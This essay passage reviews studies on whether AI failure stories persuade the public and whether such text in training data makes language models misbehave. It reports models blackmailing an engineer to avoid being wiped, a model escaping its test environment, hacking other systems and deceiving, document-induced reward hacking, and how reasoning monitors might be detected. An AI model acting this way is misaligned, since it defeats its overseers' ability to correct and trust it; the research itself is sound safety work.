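### What happens when researchers test it

Visitor numbers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and few experiments have tested this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that little work has examined how audiences revise their beliefs after hearing structured arguments about AI risk. None of the experiments described here used Critch's story, Christiano's or AI 2027.

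The most relevant study began as Tabi Ward's honours thesis. Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story to read, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

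Concern rose after both versions, but significantly more after the version with a victim. Readers also rated that version as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically explained the difference in concern. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one set in the future.

Everyone in this experiment read a story, so part of the rise may have come simply from spending a few minutes thinking about AI. The comparison between the two versions doesn't have this problem. It suggests that people are the most useful part of a story, and the 2021 stories have almost none. In Critch's, humanity runs out of oxygen, but the reader never meets an individual person.

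Plain arguments seem to change people's minds very little. In 2024 AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. Of these people, 65% kept the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier and much smaller round, the arguments came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

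One of the eleven was a decoy containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People may therefore call a text about AI risk compelling without changing their minds, so favourable comments under a forum story are weak evidence that it persuaded anyone.

Field compared a vivid narrative with an argument directly, using AI experts. Each respondent read one of four texts:

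- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the case for worrying about alignment;
- Bill Joy's older essay about dangerous technologies;
- a dramatic near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *Wired* article about AI that doesn't mention AGI or extinction.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Concern increased slightly, but there was no statistically significant difference between the texts. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One complained of finding "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

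This null result is weak, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, the average shifts in two groups have to differ by roughly

2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

before the difference counts as significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Effects of reading a short text are usually smaller than that, so Field would probably have missed a real one. The texts also differed in author and subject as well as in form.

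In much larger experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people headlines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. This counts against the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems people already have. According to the University of Zurich's summary, respondents still worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Headlines also don't describe a sequence of events, so these experiments give little evidence about what a story adds.

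Two surveys without control groups produced more dramatic figures. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But they were judging how their own views had changed, just after reading material plainly meant to change them.

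The other survey took place at Harvard in March 2026, at a public event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered the same questions at the beginning and the end. By the end, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. People who attend such an event aren't typical of the public, and these attendees heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions, so even a large shift in their views couldn't show what a story had contributed.

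### Feeling close and changing one's mind

Researchers who study other risks have tested stories more carefully. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter in the voice of somebody in the future, or a similar letter in the voice of their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policy or how much they gave to an environmental charity.

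In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people write stories in which a disaster affected them personally. Participants told a program about their lives, then spent several minutes writing with its help. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Some participants read an expert's story on the same subject instead, and others used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

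The table gives the differences between these groups in standard deviations. The last row is the second minus the first, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Comparison | Science funding: risk feels close | Science funding: policy support | Satellites: risk feels close | Satellites: policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Personal story against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
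| Expert's story against irrelevant writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The last row is the most relevant, because a published failure story, like the expert's story, is the same for every reader. The expert's stories made the risk feel about half a standard deviation closer but hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. The satellite experiment is the better comparison, because its expert's story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about the everyday effects of an attack, while the science funding story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

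The personal stories had more effect on people who knew little about the subject. In the science-funding experiment, people unfamiliar with the issue felt the risk was 0.55 standard deviations closer after a personal story than after the expert's story, while the difference for everyone else was only 0.16. This is encouraging for anyone writing for outsiders. It also suggests that the 2024 request was right to ask for stories about fairly limited AI, since readers can more easily imagine such a system in their own workplace than a superintelligence.

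Dakara and Pfau promised only that stories would make abstract risks tangible and relatable, and these experiments suggest that stories can do that for other risks. Many people who want to reach outsiders also hope to win support for acting on the risk, but the experiments give much less reason to expect that from a story alone.

### The accident in the middle of the message

By 2026, advocates could take some of their examples from real events. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. One sequence of messages in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm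 to children. It then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others, including the company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. The messages about future catastrophes came after that.

Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, have little feel for exponential growth, and don't see their own lives in stories about extinction.

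The two sets of results are consistent. People respond to what is near them, and an AI breaking out of its test environment became much nearer in the summer of 2026. Nobody could dismiss the incident as science fiction, as readers had dismissed parts of AI 2027. This supports the view that real events did more than stories to make the public worry, but it is far from proof. Engagious was looking for messages that appealed to small groups, not measuring why the country had become concerned, and reading AI 2027 beforehand might have led some people to take the incident more seriously.

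Some of the attention that AI 2027 received was probably also due to Kokotajlo's own history. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this meant giving up equity worth millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours told its listeners about this before the interview began, and its video mentions his successful predictions from 2021 before describing the plot. Readers who couldn't assess the scenario could still see that he had been right before and had been willing to lose money over his concerns. He might have attracted much of that attention with an ordinary report.

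Researchers could separate these influences by giving some people an account of the incident, others a failure story and others both, with and without the author's biography. They would also need to ask participants again some months later, since most studies so far measured opinions within minutes of reading.

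## Can publishing failure stories do harm?

AI companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes failure stories and forum discussions of them. Some researchers worry that models trained on this text will learn to behave like the AIs described in it. This is the most studied of the possible harms. A story might also give someone a usable plan, or lead people to focus on one danger and neglect others.

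### How a prediction could make itself true

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. A language model first learns to predict text. To continue a story in which engineers want to switch off an AI, it has to predict what that AI would do. In many stories, the AI resists.
2. In post-training, developers teach the model to play a helpful assistant. The assistant is also an AI, so what the model expects of AIs in general may affect how it plays the part.
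3. This later training covers only some situations. The assistant may meet one that it doesn't cover, such as finding a plan to replace it in a company's email.
4. The model falls back on its earlier expectations and acts like an AI in a story.

Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he argued that training a model to predict essays about powerful AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and the leading companies to act quickly if the effect proved real. He was less certain about its size, and told Transformer for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

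### Training models on bad examples

Anthropic had already published some evidence in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude, the company's model. Some documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Others said Claude never does this. None contained an example of reward hacking. In the largest model, the first kind of document raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

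Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's answers, and left small increases in milder misbehaviour. But a tendency that no longer shows may come back. In a further experiment, the researchers put models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training into an environment that encouraged cheating. Those that had earlier been trained on the bad documents began seeking reward much more than the others.

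In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

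The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from texts on AI safety. One is based on AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself. In that question, the model chooses between designing a successor that adopts its developers' goals and one that secretly keeps the model's own. The invented documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left the other situations out of the documents to see whether any effect would extend to them.

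| What the model read | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad documents had little effect. They raised the average rate of bad choices from slightly below half to about half, which is what guessing would produce, and had no effect in the other situations. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing failure stories.

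All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added these documents only near the end of the initial training, the harm lasted.

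These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After the initial training, researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training that might hide differences between them.

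The copies still ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller than in the smaller models. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour on most tests, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the copy trained on good ones. The copies did not differ significantly overall when they worked as agents. OpenAI had no good explanation for why bad documents sometimes helped, but suggested that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind might help a model learn good behaviour faster.

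### The blackmail test

The best-known case that may be self-fulfilling misalignment comes from a test in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In May 2026 Anthropic publicly blamed the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

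The research behind that statement is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They thought the model had most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by retraining it without science fiction.

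They did add better stories. Training on a large set of documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with fiction about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about events as ordinary as a difficult conversation. The benefit of the documents about Claude's character lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a small set of chats in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on this kind of test even further, to nearly zero. This suggests that although stories can help, developers have more direct ways to correct what a model has learned from its training text.

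Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect of such documents is easy to undo. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights to assign ships to trade routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

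This weakens the case for making AI safe by training it on stories of good behaviour. It also somewhat eases the worry about publishing stories of bad behaviour, because the same thing happened in reverse. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after the researchers changed 2% of the examples. A few demonstrations seem to outweigh a large amount of such text, provided that developers know which behaviour to demonstrate.

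### Should people stop writing them?

Some readers of AI 2027 say that the scenario could help bring about the disaster it describes. The AI Futures Project, which published it, replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining data does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean".

The quantities in the experiments support the second point. A story of 5,000 words is about 6,700 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of invented documents to the main stage of training, equivalent to

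5,000,000,000 / 6,700 ≈ 750,000 stories

Most of the effect Hu and colleagues measured appeared within about 59 million tokens, or roughly 9,000 stories, but they used those in a separate stage of training where each document has more influence. A popular story also leads to summaries, reviews and arguments, though not hundreds of thousands of them. A single author is unlikely to make a difference, though all the writing about AI together might. Only the companies that choose the training data can do much about that combined effect.

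If later experiments show that the effect is serious, the AI Futures Project thinks companies should solve it by cleaning their training data. It also points out that if bad stories can make an AI worse, good ones should be able to make it better. It admits an exception, which applies especially to detailed stories. If a scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in it, even though it would never have identified with the Terminator.

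Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had raised the question of blame in a comment on Turner's post. He agreed with Turner's argument but asked for a disclaimer saying that people need to discuss openly how AI could go wrong, and that any remedy should change the AIs, not the discussion. Turner at first found this too defensive, then added a note telling readers to "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other tokens.

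Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that it was hard to imagine a world in which writing about misalignment had been a mistake. He reasoned that the writing did no damage if training on human text can't produce a misaligned AI, and that if it can, somebody had to say so before developers could take precautions. The writing would be a mistake only if human text were safe apart from the parts about misaligned AI, but those parts already included *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This argument defends the early warnings well, but it is a weaker defence of the thousandth story on the same theme, since developers already know about the danger and the amount of such text may matter.

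Filtering also has a drawback. The commenter Raemon wanted to use early advanced AI to help align its successors, and an AI that knows nothing about how alignment fails would be little use for that. Turner replied that he was worried training AIs on claims that AIs deceive would make them do it, and that he wasn't trying to keep them ignorant of deception. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues avoid this conflict, because in many of them an AI considers doing something harmful, explains why it won't, and does the right thing. However, models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

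### What to leave out

Some threats may still be better kept private. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post from early 2025 prompted by Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, recommends discussing most threat models in public. It makes exceptions for those that nobody has published, that only a specialist would think of, or that would be especially horrific. Secrecy would shut out researchers outside major organisations, and the author expected threat models to improve when many people can comment on them. One reader offered to look into showing some posts only to logged-in users, which might keep programs that collect training data from reading those posts.

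A human reader could also misuse the details. Alex Lawsen's *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023) begins with a scenario in which AI gives would-be terrorists scientific knowledge they would otherwise lack. They might get it by bypassing the safeguards on a released model, or because someone leaks or steals the model itself. This would threaten humanity only if the knowledge helped attackers more than defenders and an achievable amount of it were enough for a catastrophe. Lawsen suspected that both were true, but judged the reasons "on-net harmful to discuss further".

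Lawsen describes the decisions that make an attack possible and leaves out how to carry one out. Most failure stories lose nothing by omitting such details. Critch's production web and Christiano's sensors contain no usable instructions, and a reader doesn't need to know how to break into a substation to judge whether grid operators would lay off their dispatchers. In Lawsen's scenario, though, the missing details are the ones a sceptic would most want to check, so the sceptic has to trust the author. An author can show them privately to a specialist, who can then say publicly whether the omitted step is plausible.

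Some details might be useful mainly to an AI. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Tice and colleagues warned that detailed accounts of this technique could help a model work out when somebody is watching. They suggested filtering out such accounts even if developers keep ordinary discussion of misalignment.

### One danger at a time

People may also prepare only for the disaster they can picture. Lawsen raised this worry about real accidents. By 2023, chatbots had threatened and lied to people, but Lawsen knew of nobody who had deliberately used one to cause serious harm. If chatbot misbehavior and deliberate misuse need different safeguards, society might respond to the accidents it has seen and prevent only the first. A vivid story could have the same effect. Yudkowsky similarly feared that people who start from *The Matrix* will keep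 comparing the future with it.

AI Impacts hoped a wide collection of stories would make people's thinking less biased. Lawsen's list has a similar aim. It responds to forecasts such as Carlsmith's, which break one failure story into a chain of claims and so may miss dangers that don't fit the chain. Lawsen still thought people working on alignment should have some particular scenario in mind, so that they know what they are trying to prevent.

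Nobody seems to have measured either effect. In their experiments with headlines, Hoes and Gilardi asked people what they were concerned about, not what they would prepare for. Among specialists, the famous stories hadn't replaced other ideas by 2020, since the researchers whom Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed took catastrophes outside the listed scenarios seriously. But most of those other ideas had no public write-up, so a newcomer would have come across only the well-known ones.

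### What the advocates expected

The people who asked for failure stories between 2019 and 2022 paid little attention to these harms. AI Impacts came closest to the worry about crowding out, since it wanted a variety of stories, but its 2021 project page doesn't mention training data or dangerous details. That year, Christiano listed five possible reasons why so few people wrote such stories. The only harm he mentioned was to the author, whose mistakes critics might exploit. Kokotajlo considered how chatbots would learn to talk about themselves, but not what later models would learn from conversations posted online.

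Gwern used the mechanism in 2022 as the turning point of the story about Clippy. Three years later, a commenter recommended the story to Turner's readers to illustrate how a self-fulfilling prophecy might play out.
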